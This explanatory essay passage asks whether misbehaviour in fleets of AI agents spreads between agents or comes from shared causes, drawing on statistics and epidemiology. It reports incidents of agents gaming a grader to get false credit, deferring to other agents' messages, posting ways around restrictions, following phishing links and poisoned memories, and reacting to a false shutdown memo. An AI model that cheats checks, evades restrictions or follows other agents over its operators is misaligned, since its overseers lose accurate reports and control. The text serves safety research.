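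The best reply to the critic is that contagion concerns what happens after the first deviation, whatever caused it. In a large enough fleet, one agent will eventually deviate by chance, and a trigger may cause several to deviate. The experiments test whether other agents then go along, by changing what an agent reads while keeping its weights and surroundings the same. This change raised DeepSeek's harm rate from 5 to 85 percent. If an incident had the same rates, and the agents that read the message were otherwise like those that did not, then at least 94 percent of the readers who misbehaved (80 of every 85) would have done so because of what they read.

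That calculation works only if the 5 percent rate held on the day of the incident. Suppose a trigger, such as the broken test program in the earlier example, had already raised the rate among agents that had not read the message to 60 percent, while 85 percent of readers still misbehaved. The same formula would then attribute as few as 25 in every 85 cases among readers, or 29 percent, to the message. Wu and colleagues, whose work began with the reports about OpenAI's agents, do not settle whether contagion or a common cause explains those incidents. They suggest that a hidden channel might explain how so many agents ended up on the same message board, or that the agents might have had common inputs or found the board independently.

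## The case that records of who failed cannot decide between them

Contagion and common cause can both fit the same list of failures. Some economists and statisticians have argued that, for people, such a list cannot show which explanation is right. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, noted that many economists explained similar behavior by causes acting on each person separately, while sociologists and social psychologists usually explained it by social influence. He thought the disagreement could persist because the available data on behavior could not readily separate the two hypotheses.

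### The reflection problem

Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, distinguishes three reasons why members of a group might act alike. In an endogenous interaction, a person's behavior depends on how the others behave, while in a contextual interaction it depends on what the others are like. With correlated effects, people don't influence each other but act alike because they are similar or face the same conditions. A pupil might do well at school because classmates do well, because classmates come from prosperous families, or because the whole class has a good teacher.

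An agent might likewise cheat because its teammates cheat. It might also cheat because its teammates have hard tasks and fill the shared notes with reports of dead ends, which discourage it from trying honestly even if none of them cheats. Or it might cheat because the whole team has the same careless prompt. The first two cases both count as contagion here, but cheating can lead to more cheating only if agents respond to the cheating itself. Manski's example of such feedback is a school that tutors some of its pupils. If achievement depends on classmates' achievement, the tutoring also helps the untutored pupils, and their progress in turn helps the tutored ones.

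Suppose an operator runs many teams and records how hard each agent's task was and whether it cheated. Let y be an agent's chance of cheating, z the difficulty of its own task, and ȳ and z̄ the averages of these for its team. A simple version of Manski's linear model is

y = a + bȳ + cz̄ + dz + e.

Here b measures the influence of teammates' cheating, c the influence of their tasks, and d the effect of the agent's own task, while e stands for anything else the team shares, such as its prompt. Averaging both sides over the team gives ȳ = a + bȳ + (c + d)z̄ + e, and therefore

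ȳ = [a + (c + d)z̄ + e] / (1 − b).

The team's cheating rate is thus a product of the other quantities. Substituting it into the first equation gives

y = a/(1 − b) + [(c + bd)/(1 − b)]z̄ + dz + e/(1 − b).

The operator can estimate the number in front of z, which is d, and the number in front of z̄. But the second number combines b and c, and no amount of this kind of data can separate them. If both numbers come out at 0.3, at least three explanations fit equally well. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the operator gave half of each team better instructions that lowered those agents' own chance of cheating by 10 percentage points.

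| Explanation | b | c | Number in front of z̄ | Change in the other half of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates' cheating spreads | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | falls 5 points |
| Teammates' reports of hard tasks discourage the agent | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | none |
| Teams with harder tasks also had a laxer prompt, which nobody recorded | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | none |

Manski adds that researchers can sometimes distinguish the two kinds of influence from correlated effects, but only if people's characteristics vary in certain ways within and between groups. He calls this difficulty the reflection problem, because someone who saw a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously could not tell from the movements alone whether the image caused the person's movements or reflected them.

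The problem is worse when the investigator does not know who belongs to which group. Suppose three teams have cheating rates of 10, 40 and 70 percent. An agent picked at random from a team has a chance of cheating equal to that team's rate, so a regression of each agent's cheating on its team's rate gives a slope of exactly 1. Grouping the agents by the first letter of their file names would also give a slope of 1, as long as the groups' rates differed. Outcomes alone therefore cannot refute a claim that members of any such group influence each other, as Manski points out. Operators often do not know the real groups, because agents can interact through channels that nobody intended.

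Manski describes some ways to separate the effects, each of which needs outside knowledge. For instance, if people respond to what their group did earlier, a researcher who knows the length of the delay can tell the effects apart. He also recommends experiments and asking people directly about their interactions.

### A hidden trait behind both contact and behavior

Manski's problem concerns the average behavior of a group. Shalizi and Thomas show that knowing exactly who had contact with whom does not solve it. Their argument uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Ian and Joey, the friends on the bridge, can illustrate it.

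Ian has a taste for thrills that no researcher has measured. It affects both whether he is friends with Joey and whether he jumps today. Joey's taste for thrills likewise affects the friendship and whether Joey jumped yesterday. What Ian did yesterday also affects what he does today. The dispute is over whether Joey's jumping yesterday affects whether Ian jumps today, which it can do only if the two are friends.

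Statisticians call the friendship a collider, meaning a common effect of two causes. Ian's and Joey's tastes may be unrelated in the whole population, but people with similar tastes tend to become friends, so among friends the tastes are correlated. If Joey jumped yesterday, he probably likes thrills. Ian, as his friend, probably does too, so Ian is more likely to jump today. Joey's jump therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey has no influence on him. A researcher who studies only pairs of friends introduces this correlation by selecting them.

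Adjusting for what Ian did yesterday does not close the path, because past behavior is only partial evidence of a hidden trait. Ogburn gives the example of Pat and Lee, students who become friends because recent injuries have forced both to give up competitive running. Pat gains weight within a few months and Lee by the end of the school year. Their weights when they met would not have revealed the injuries that later made both heavier. Shalizi and Thomas add that neither including a third person in the graph nor assuming that all the relationships are linear solves the problem.

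A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of agents, and in each pair the later agent read the earlier one's notes. Half the agents are stuck, meaning they cannot solve their tasks honestly. Stuck agents cheat 60 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, and reading the notes doesn't change either rate. But stuck agents tend to search in the same places, so both agents are stuck in 400 pairs, neither is stuck in 400, and only one is stuck in 200. In half of those 200 pairs, the stuck agent is the earlier one.

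| Earlier agent | Pairs | Later agent was stuck | Later agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 350 | 250 (71%) | 160 (46%) |
| Did not cheat | 650 | 250 (38%) | 190 (29%) |

Agents that read a cheater's notes were 1.6 times as likely to cheat as agents that read an honest agent's notes. An operator who has recorded only contacts and cheating could easily mistake this for contagion, because the explanation is in the third column, which that operator doesn't have. If the agents had paired up at random, the later agent would have cheated in 35 percent of pairs in each row.

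A message board can sort agents in the same way if agents already looking for a shortcut are the most likely to find it. Its readers would then cheat more often than non-readers even if the posts had changed no agent's behavior. This is the main difficulty in interpreting the message board in the Hugging Face attack.

Contagion can also be mistaken for a common cause. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with two types of people, who mostly knew others of their own type. Each person's first choice between two options was a coin flip. At every step, one random person nearly always copied a random neighbor's choice and very occasionally took the opposite one. Type had no effect on choice, yet after a while one type favored one option, and later in the same run the association reversed. Now suppose agents with database tasks share one folder and agents with web tasks share another. If an agent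 in the database folder happens to cheat and others there copy it, the operator would see cheating concentrated among the database tasks and might wrongly blame the tasks.

### How strong the hidden trait would have to be

Shalizi and Thomas conclude that this kind of evidence cannot establish contagion without strong assumptions. They do not conclude that contagion is rare. They call the obvious remedy, identifying and measuring every relevant cause, "Utopian", and sketch three others.

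One method ignores the contacts. The researcher splits the population at random into two halves, tests whether the earlier behavior of one half helps to predict the later behavior of the other, and averages over many splits. Because the method does not select pairs by their ties, it does not open the path through the collider. Shalizi and Thomas warn that it may rarely detect real influence, and that it fails if one person's hidden trait affects another person directly. It would probably also mislead in a fleet of agents with a common trigger. If a test program breaks at noon and stays broken, cheating in one half just after noon will predict cheating an hour later in the other half, even if no agent influences another.

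Another approach is to divide the network into tightly connected clusters and compare people within the same cluster, assuming that its members share the hidden trait. Shalizi and Thomas expect this to reduce the bias in some cases but usually not to remove it, and a wrong division could make it worse.

The remaining suggestion, that data may limit the size of an effect even when they cannot determine it, has led to the most further work. In the example with the stuck agents, the ratio was 1.6 without any influence. With perfect sorting, where stuck agents read only stuck agents' notes and the rest read only each other's, it would have been about 2.1. An operator who observed a ratio of 3 could therefore rule out being stuck as the whole explanation, if half the agents were stuck and those agents cheated at 60 percent and the others at 10.

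Researchers don't know those figures in real cases, so they try a range of them to see how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result. This is called sensitivity analysis. *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (Clark, 2026) applies it to pairs who are already in contact. The effect of interest is the ratio of a person's risk if the contact had acted earlier to their risk if the contact had not, with the tie and the rest of the network unchanged. How far the observed ratio is from this one depends on how differently the hidden trait is distributed among people whose contacts acted and people whose contacts did not. In the table above, 71 percent of one group was stuck, against 38 percent of the other. Clark divides the observed ratio by factors that represent the strongest hidden trait the researcher is willing to allow. If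 the result stays above 1 after allowing for sampling error, some contagion remains.

Clark's test case is the U.S. House of Representatives' vote on the 2008 bank rescue, the Troubled Asset Relief Program. The bill failed on September 29 and passed in amended form four days later, after 58 members switched from no to yes. Members with ties to each other may share an ideology or face pressure from similar constituents, so similar votes are weak evidence of influence. The observed ratio suggested that votes had spread between connected members. That result held when Clark allowed for mild homophily, but not for moderate or strong homophily. In his simulations, the method detected real contagion less often as it allowed for stronger hidden traits.

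Clark's bounds cover only hidden traits that stay fixed between the two observations. An agent's hidden traits may change, because it can start a task with good prospects and be stuck an hour later. The bounds also leave out unmeasured changes in the surroundings, which Ogburn treats separately as environmental confounding. In her fast food example, one student starts eating at the new restaurants immediately, while the other holds out for several months, until winter weather and exams. The delay makes it look as if one student followed the other, though each was responding to the restaurants. If the restaurants had affected everyone in a known neighborhood, a researcher could limit comparisons to students who lived there. Ogburn thinks this works when the communities are clearly defined, which they often are not.

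### Whether complete logs remove the problem

One reply to the skeptics is available for AI agents but not for people. Shalizi and Thomas show that researchers can identify contagion if the traits they observe carry all of the hidden trait's effect on behavior, or all of its effect on who has contact with whom. This is rarely true of people. But apart from random sampling, an agent's next step depends only on its weights and its context, and an operator can record both, so a complete transcript would seem to contain every trait that matters. Shalizi and Thomas wrote about people, so this reply and the objections to it are inferences from their condition, not their own results.

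The reply is right in principle, but it requires much more than a record of each agent's model, prompt and task. Copies that start out identical diverge through sampling. For example, one copy may list the files on a shared drive, which makes it more likely to find both the message board and the answer file. This inclination to explore arose by chance and appears nowhere in the prompt, yet it affects both contact and behavior, as a hidden trait would. Only the transcript of the run shows it, so an operator who kept only the commands or a summary may have lost it.

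Even a full transcript, which includes the text of the task, may not show how hard the model finds it. An agent that has failed twice may be nearly finished or hopelessly stuck. An operator can estimate difficulty by giving each task to many fresh, isolated copies and counting how many solve it honestly. That takes extra runs, and it may miss temporary problems in the original run, such as a broken tool.

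Unlogged channels can also hide who wrote an instruction. If an agent fetched a file over an open path like the one Wu and colleagues found, its transcript would contain the file's text but might not identify the author. The operator might reasonably assume the file was part of the task environment and attribute the misbehavior to a common cause, when another agent had written the instructions.

Even with a perfect log, the investigator lacks a fair comparison. To isolate the effect of a note, the investigator needs two agents that were alike in every relevant way except that only one read it. Clark's method likewise assumes that both kinds of pair exist at each level of the hidden trait. But after a few dozen steps, no two transcripts are the same. The investigator has to reduce them to a few features, such as the number of failed attempts or the time spent searching, and any relevant difference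 those features miss is hidden again. Rerunning the same agent from its saved transcript without the note avoids the need for matching, but that is an experiment rather than an analysis of the record.

Having many agents also helps less than it appears to. Ogburn explains that when people's outcomes correlate, each additional person adds less new information. She gives a formula for the effective sample size, the number of independent people who would provide as much information. If the outcomes of every two agents in a fleet of n correlate at ρ, the formula becomes n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size is about 20. Treating the 1,000 as independent would therefore greatly overstate the certainty of the results, even if the log had captured every hidden trait. Ten separate fleets of 100 agents, with the same correlation within each fleet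 and no contact or shared trigger between fleets, would have an effective sample size of about 170.

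## The case that both act at once: shared weights as shared susceptibility

Contagion and a common cause can operate in the same incident, and shared weights may lie behind both. Copies of a model that tend to make the same mistakes may also tend to fall for the same message. Shared susceptibility is this tendency, built into the weights, to react alike to a trigger or a message. For example, a note saying that everyone is using the answer folder might persuade most copies of one model but few copies of another. If hundreds of copies of the first model read the note and cheat, both the note and the weights contributed to the cheating.

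The attack on Hugging Face may be an example of both causes acting at once. OpenAI's agents had practiced working as subagents, which take their tasks from another agent. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making them defer to other agents. If so, every copy came to the message board with the same tendency to defer, but a copy working alone would have had no other agent to defer to.

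### One agent's risk

Let a be the chance that an agent misbehaves on its own, b the chance that it adopts the misbehavior each time it reads a message suggesting it, and k the number of such messages it reads. The agent behaves well only if it does not fail alone, which has probability 1 − a, and also resists all k messages, which has probability (1 − b)^k. Its total risk is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)^k.

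If a is 0.02, b is 0.4 and k is 3, P is about 0.79. The table shows how many of 1,000 agents we would expect to misbehave, and how that number changes when an operator changes one thing.

| Change | a | b | k | Agents that misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.4 | 3 | 788 |
| Cut all contact | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 | 20 |
| Use a less receptive model | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3 | 160 |
| Block one of the three messages | 0.02 | 0.4 | 2 | 647 |
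| Halve the chance of failing alone | 0.01 | 0.4 | 3 | 786 |

In the last row, a company that tests its agents one at a time could halve the failure rate in those tests and prevent only two of 788 cases.

With these numbers, contagion can also look like a defect in one model. Suppose the fleet contains 1,000 copies of the receptive model and 1,000 of the other, and all of them read the same three messages. The operator would count 788 failures in the first group and 160 in the second, and might blame the weights alone, even though both groups would have had 20 failures without contact.

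The formula assumes that each message has an independent chance of succeeding. But an agent that ignored the first message may ignore the next two for the same reason. If 40 percent of agents would adopt the idea after one message and the rest never would, three messages achieve no more than one, and P is about 0.41 instead of 0.79. Messages can also reinforce each other. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), three models chose a position after reading the positions of other AI assistants. As support for a position grew, the chance of choosing it followed an S-shaped curve under five wordings of the prompt. One more message in favor has a larger effect near the steep middle of such a curve than at the start.

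The formula also treats k as fixed. In a real fleet, agents that resist a message do not pass it on, so a less receptive model would usually reduce k as well as b. The count could then fall well below 160.

### Why the shares add up to more than 100 percent

Cutting contact would prevent 768 of the 788 cases, so 97 percent of the risk is attributable to contact. Using the less receptive model would prevent 628, so about 80 percent is attributable to the weights, and the two shares add up to 177 percent.

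Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a disease as having several possible mechanisms, each a set of component causes that together are enough to produce it. Removing any one component stops its mechanism. For example, smoking causes lung cancer only in combination with other factors, including those that make a person susceptible. One case of a disease can therefore be fully attributable to each of several components.

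If we assume that switching models can prevent misbehavior but never cause it, the 788 cases fall into three groups. In 628, the agent needed both the message and the receptive weights to misbehave, so these cases count toward both shares. In another 140, the agent needed a message but would have adopted it even with the less receptive weights. The remaining 20 agents would have misbehaved without a message. Sampling luck also played a part in many of these cases.

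Such shares, when calculated for separate exposures, do not add up to the joint share and can sum to more than 1, according to *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* gives an example of people treating them as parts of a whole. Reports that the major risk factors for breast cancer account for about 25 percent of cases have led people to infer that the other 75 percent is unexplained. An operator who made the same mistake about the fleet would conclude that if contact explains 97 percent, the weights can explain at most 3 percent.

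The order of the remedies also affects how much each appears to achieve. If the operator switches models first, the switch prevents 628 cases and cutting contact afterward prevents another 140. If the operator cuts contact first, that prevents 768 cases, and switching models afterward prevents no more because there are no messages left for the new model to resist.

Rothman and Greenland add that the strength of one component depends on how common the others are. If each agent read 30 messages instead of three, nearly every copy of the receptive model would misbehave. So would 79 percent of the less receptive copies, because a 5 percent chance per message accumulates over 30 messages. The share attributable to the weights would drop from 80 to 21 percent, even though the weights had not changed.

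A cause can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* uses Rothman's example of cholera, in which drinking contaminated water is not enough to make someone ill, but is necessary if it is part of every mechanism that causes the disease. In the fleet, reading a message is not sufficient for misbehavior, because 60 percent of readings have no effect. It is also not necessary in general, because 2 percent of agents misbehave without reading one. But most of the agents that misbehaved would not have done so if they had read no messages.

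### Agents that would have failed either way

Some agents' misbehavior has more than one complete set of causes. In epidemiology, Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, call such causes redundant, because the person would have fallen ill even without one of them. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination, and the usual example is a victim whom two people shoot at the same moment.

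About 16 of the 1,000 agents would both fail alone and adopt the idea from a message. They would still fail if contact were cut, so they do not count toward the 97 percent, even if a message was what persuaded them. Many more agents are overdetermined by the messages themselves. On average, 432 would find exactly one of the three messages persuasive, and 352 would find two or three persuasive. Those 352 would still fail if any one message were blocked. Each message therefore accounts for only 18 percent of the cases, and the three shares sum to 54 percent, although the messages together account for 97 percent. The sum of the shares rises when causes must combine and falls when one cause can replace another.

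Redundancy can almost hide a real influence. Gatto and Campbell warn that it may make a true cause of disease appear not to be a cause. Suppose a broken test program would by itself make 95 percent of the agents cheat. Three messages with b at 0.4 would by themselves persuade 784 of 1,000 agents, but adding them would raise the number who cheat only from 950 to 989. An investigator who compared exposed and isolated agents would find a difference of 39 and might conclude that the messages were weak.

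A message can also make an agent misbehave earlier than it otherwise would have. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen that may cause asthma earlier in people who would eventually have developed it anyway. The usual formulas cannot count such cases as caused by the allergen. Similarly, an agent that would have opened the forbidden folder at 5 p.m. on its own might open it at 9 a.m. because of a note. A count at the end of the day would attribute nothing to the note, but without the note, an operator who locked the folder at noon would have kept the agent out.

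### How much susceptibility depends on the model

Wu and colleagues gave their agents unsafe histories and found that the value of b varies widely between models. They also tested two services that could receive the history only as plain text. The one offering DeepSeek V4 Flash did harm in all 20 scenarios, and the one labeled GPT-5.5 did so in 10 of 19. Neither did any harm on ordinary tasks. Models also differ in how readily they copy a cheat, which randomized experiments can measure more directly.

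More capable models are not reliably more resistant. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was susceptible, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as resistant as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Susceptibility also crossed company boundaries, since messages evolved against Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash. And b depends on more than the weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro became less resistant when the file that normally described the agent's character was blank, and the short warning stopped the action messages without any change to the weights.

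Research on subliminal learning suggests a more unusual dependence on weights. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, which contained no reference to the animal, and the student often came to prefer it too. The preference passed between models developed from the same base model, but generally not between models developed from different ones.

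Researchers dispute how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in open models from the Qwen and Gemma families but not in Llama 3.1. They attribute it to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the wording around the question. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 percent if its instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9 percent if the instructions were blank. However, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports strong transfer in a Qwen model of the same size and rules out the fine-tuning procedure itself as the source of the preference.

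Subliminal learning happens during training, which changes the weights, so it cannot explain how an idea passed in one afternoon between running agents whose weights stayed the same. But it could explain how different models came to share a weakness beforehand. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reports that an agent's habit of deleting files passed to a student model trained on records of the agent's work.

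A related effect does occur in conversation. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tried every three-digit number in a Qwen model's instructions to see which ones made it favor particular animals. Telling it to love 613, for instance, made it more likely to name the lion as its favorite. They then set up a chain of six agents, told the first to love such a number and spread that love, and let each agent talk to the next. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

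Conversations about random numbers also changed the agents' answers, so Weckbecker and colleagues used them as a baseline. On average, the second agent named the lion 6.3 times as often after a conversation about a lion-linked number as after one about a random number, and the last agent 2.1 times as often. At the end of the chain, the effect was still statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. When the researchers chose numbers that made the model more or less truthful, the average difference in accuracy was one percentage point or less, so the experiment is weak evidence about serious misbehavior.

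It is a clear example of joint causation, though, because the model needs both the number and weights that link the number to lions. Weckbecker and colleagues expect that agents on another model might pick up the liking for 613 but not the liking for lions, since the links differ between models. An investigator who read the messages would see agents discussing a number, and could easily attribute their shared liking for lions to the weights alone.

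### Whether "both" is an answer

Saying "both" can be a way to avoid answering. Weights play a part in everything a language model agent does, so an investigator can name them as a cause of any incident without being wrong. If the agents also had some contact with each other, "both" will nearly always be true.

A second fleet might have the same k of 3 as the fleet in the table, but with a at 0.7 and b at 0.05. About 743 agents in 1,000 would misbehave in the second fleet, close to the 788 in the first, and both causes act in each. But cutting contact would prevent 768 cases in the first fleet and only 43 in the second. An investigator who reported only that both causes were acting would not have helped the operators decide whether to disconnect their agents.

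A question about a specific intervention still has one answer, however many causes were at work. *Unraveling Causality* points out that the model of component causes addresses "why does it happen?" while potential outcomes address "what if?", and an operator deciding what to do needs an answer to the second. But "What if the weights had been different?" has no single answer until someone names the replacement. In the first fleet, a model with b at 0.05 would have prevented 80 percent of the cases, while one with b at 0.2 would have prevented 37 percent.

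The answer "both" is therefore useful when it comes with estimates of a, b and k. An investigator could estimate a by running isolated copies on the same task, b by showing the message to fresh copies, and k from a record of what each agent read.

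## What the timing of failures shows

Running isolated copies and reading full transcripts takes time, but an operator usually learns early when each agent failed. Epidemiologists often start from the same kind of information. They plot how many people fell ill in each hour, day or week. This graph, called an epidemic curve, gives a first indication of how the illness reached people.

### Three shapes from real outbreaks

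The CDC, the US public health agency, teaches three main shapes. In a point source outbreak, people encounter the cause over a short time, such as at one meal. Cases rise quickly to a peak and fall more gradually, and most occur within one incubation period, the time between exposure and the first symptoms. Food poisoning from the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* has an incubation period of 1 to 6 hours, so, according to a CDC lesson, all the cases from one meal should appear in that time. In Maryland in 2008, *Salmonella* cases peaked around August 24 and 25 and then tapered off. *Salmonella* takes 12 to 36 hours on average to cause illness, so counting back from the peak suggests exposure around August 23 or 24. According to another CDC lesson, investigators count back this way to know where to look for the source.

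In a continuous common source outbreak, people are exposed to the same source for days, weeks or longer. During the 2008–2009 *Salmonella* outbreak from contaminated peanut butter, cases in the United States rose gradually, then plateaued from mid-October to mid-December.

An outbreak that spreads from person to person produces waves of cases. When measles spread in Aberdeen, South Dakota, between October 1970 and January 1971, each peak was taller than the last. The CDC says such peaks are one incubation period apart, which for measles is 10 days, according to training slides from the State of Oregon. More exactly, the spacing is the serial interval, the time from one person's first symptoms to the first symptoms of someone they infect. The serial interval equals the incubation period if people infect others just as their own symptoms begin.

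The CDC cautions that real curves rarely fit these shapes exactly, partly because waves can overlap and hide later peaks. The Oregon slides also list a mixed pattern, as when guests at a dinner catch something from the food and then infect their families.

### Growth that levels off

Waves are clear only when the serial interval is regular. Suppose it averages 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. By the fourth generation, the standard deviation of the failure times has grown to 20 minutes (10 × √4), as long as the gap between generations, and the waves have merged into a smooth rise. The rise is roughly exponential at first, because each new case adds a source, and it slows as fewer people remain to infect. The logistic equation describes this:

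dI/dt = r × I × (1 − I/K).

Here I is the number affected so far, K is the number who could be affected, and r is the early growth rate. If I₀ are affected at the start, the solution is

I(t) = K / (1 + ((K − I₀)/I₀) × e^(−rt)).

Security researchers have used the same equation for computer worms.

Suppose one agent in a fleet of 1,000 starts cheating, and the number of cheaters at first doubles every half hour. In the first eight hours, the equation gives 3, 12, 44, 144, 302, 298, 139 and 42 new cheaters per hour. The running total follows the S-shaped curve associated with epidemics, but the hourly counts form a single hump, much like the curve of a point source.

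A common cause can produce exactly the same expected hourly counts as contagion. This can happen if all 1,000 agents read the same bad file at the start, never influence each other, and take about five hours on average to act on it, with a standard deviation of 1.3 hours and a suitable bell-shaped distribution. An investigator could distinguish the two explanations by giving the file to fresh, isolated copies and measuring how long they take to act. If they act within ten minutes, one reading at the start cannot explain a hump that lasts eight hours.

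The growth rate does not determine the reproduction number either. Failures double every half hour whether each agent affects two others after 30 minutes or four others after an hour.

### From patients to agents

Each term has a rough equivalent for agents.

| In a disease outbreak | In a fleet of agents |
|---|---|
| Time of exposure | When the agent read the message or encountered the trigger |
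| Onset of symptoms | The agent's first unauthorized act |
| Incubation period | Time from reading to acting |
| Serial interval | Time from one agent's first unauthorized act to that of an agent it influenced |
| End of the infectious period | End of the run or a reset, provided no text remains for others to read |

An agent can influence others before it misbehaves itself. For example, it might post a plan at 10:00, another agent might read the post and act on it at 10:10, and the first agent might carry out the plan at 11:00. The serial interval is then minus 50 minutes, and an investigator who assumed that the first agent to act was the index case would be wrong.

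An agent's incubation period also depends on things unrelated to the message, such as how busy the servers are. Counting the agent's steps between reading and acting removes some of that variation.

### Launches, memories, endings and clocks

Operators often start agents in batches, which can create peaks in failures. If an operator starts 100 agents at 9:00, 200 at 11:00 and 400 at 13:00, and each hits a broken test program about 50 minutes into its run, failures will peak at about 9:50, 11:50 and 13:50, with each peak twice as tall as the last. This looks like the measles curve from Aberdeen, although no agent has influenced another. If the operator plots each failure against the time since that agent's launch, the three peaks merge into one at about 50 minutes. If the first batch had instead left notes that led later agents to cheat, the later batches would probably fail sooner after launch,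 because the notes would already be there when those agents started.

Agents with memory can act on something days after they were exposed to it. In June 2026 the New York startup Emergence AI started eight simulated towns with ten agents in each. It released the results in September under the name Emergence World 2, as Barkley (2026) reported in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*. Seven of the towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth ran on a mixture. The fullest account is *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), from the Hungarian science site Qubit. The researchers sent the agents phishing messages in three waves, which Inc. Russia dates to days 4 to 7. The messages led to a page that promised free money and supplied code for the agents to run.

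In the town running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, an agent took the link from an old message 46 hours after the campaign ended and tried to open it again, but the page was offline by then. Techno-Science points out that a check just after the attack could have suggested the problem was over.

The 46 hours may not be an incubation period, because they are counted from the end of the campaign and not from when the agent read the link. The agent may have read the message days earlier and remembered the link, which would make the incubation period long. Or it may have first opened the message that day, in which case the incubation period may have been minutes and the rest of the delay was time the message sat unopened. A clearer case of slow incubation occurred in the same town, where one agent used the attackers' code to raise its own bank balance and set fire to the bank three days later. It expected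 the fire to create new money through a flaw in the system, roughly as the page had suggested.

On day ten, the researchers showed every agent at once a false memo about a planned law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the towns. The memo was a point source, but reactions to it lasted for days. The Gemini town passed its first constitutional amendment in response after 78 minutes, and later passed five more. In the DeepSeek town, some agents published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but over the next five days agents there cited the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times. One of the agents that published the correction made 56 of these references. An investigator who saw only these reactions might have concluded that someone was still sending false memos.

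Delays like these are possible wherever agents keep memories. In *MemSecBench* (2026), which tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, malicious instructions stayed in memory in 84.2 percent of cases, and the agents then carried them out in 50.3 percent. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) points out that a poisoned memory may look like a harmless preference or task note until an agent retrieves it for a later task.

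The end of a curve can also mislead. *Applications of Research Methods in Surveillance and Programme Evaluation* explains that a disease outbreak may fade because infected people recover or because isolation keeps them from passing it on. Agents often stop for another reason, such as a time limit that ends all their runs together. In the town on Grok 4.3, all ten agents ran out of energy on day four and the simulation shut them down, so any misbehavior there stopped without any agent recovering. An operator's intervention has the same effect. In June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company stepped in.

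Dividing the number of failures by the number of agents still active corrects for part of this. Chains of transmission need a further correction, because a chain still going when the experiment ended might have continued, and counting it as finished makes contagion look weaker than it was. Statisticians call such incomplete observations censored. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports a censoring-corrected estimate of how long its chains survive.

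Finally, clocks may be unreliable. Suppose one agent posts a note at 12:00:05 and another acts on it at 12:00:40. If the second agent's machine runs a minute slow, its log puts the act before the note. Sometimes investigators have to reconstruct times from file dates or from an upload that stamped hundreds of events with the same minute. They can still recover part of the order, because no agent can read a note before it is written. If the order is reliable, it can rule out some influence, since an agent that misbehaved before the first note existed did not get the idea from that note.

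### Thirty-four problems in 27 minutes

Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026) describes an incident with an unusually sharp change of pace. According to issue 472 of Jack Clark's AI newsletter, *Import AI*, DeepMind set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures. Their instructions forbade cheating. The agents had a bulletin board, direct messages and a shared library that published every successful submission.

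The run began at 11:18 UTC, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within the next 27 minutes, the swarm got credit for the other 34 without correctly solving them.

If solutions arrived independently at a constant rate, each of the 71 would be equally likely to fall at any point in the 84 minutes, and at least 34 would fall in the last 27 minutes about once in 240 tries. Projecting forward from the first 57 minutes gives a much lower probability. The 37 solutions in that period work out to 0.65 a minute, which predicts about 17.5 in the next 27 minutes, and the chance of 34 or more at that rate is about 1 in 3,200. The first calculation is fairer because the second treats 0.65 as the true rate, and 37 events give only a rough estimate of it.

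Both calculations are too generous because they ignore the shrinking supply of problems. If each problem instead had the same constant chance of being solved in any minute, the rate in the first 57 minutes would give a remaining problem a 29 percent chance of being solved in the next 27. We would expect about ten more solutions, and the chance of solving all 34 would be about 1 in 10^18. Even at double the rate, it would be about 1 in 15 billion. The remaining problems were also probably harder than those already solved.

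The pace therefore changed around 12:15, but the calculation doesn't show that cheating spread, because Prover-theta could have produced the whole burst alone by submitting a false proof every 48 seconds. An epidemic curve for agents should count each agent once, at its first unauthorized act, whereas a count of solved problems can include the same agent many times. The same caution applies to the activity curves from the Hugging Face attack, since one busy agent can generate many events.

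According to Jack Clark, DeepMind classified 9 percent of the agents as exploiters and 5 percent as converts, which hesitated and then cheated. Another 24 percent were whistleblowers, which refused to cheat and raised the alarm, and 62 percent never noticed the exploit. So about 14 agents cheated, including prover-theta. In the first 57 minutes, the 100 agents had found the flaw once. At that rate, the other 99 would have made about 0.5 independent discoveries in the remaining time, but 13 of them cheated. The chance of 13 independent discoveries at that rate is less than 1 in 10^14. A single discovery is a poor basis for a rate, but even at five times that rate, the chance would be roughly one in a million.

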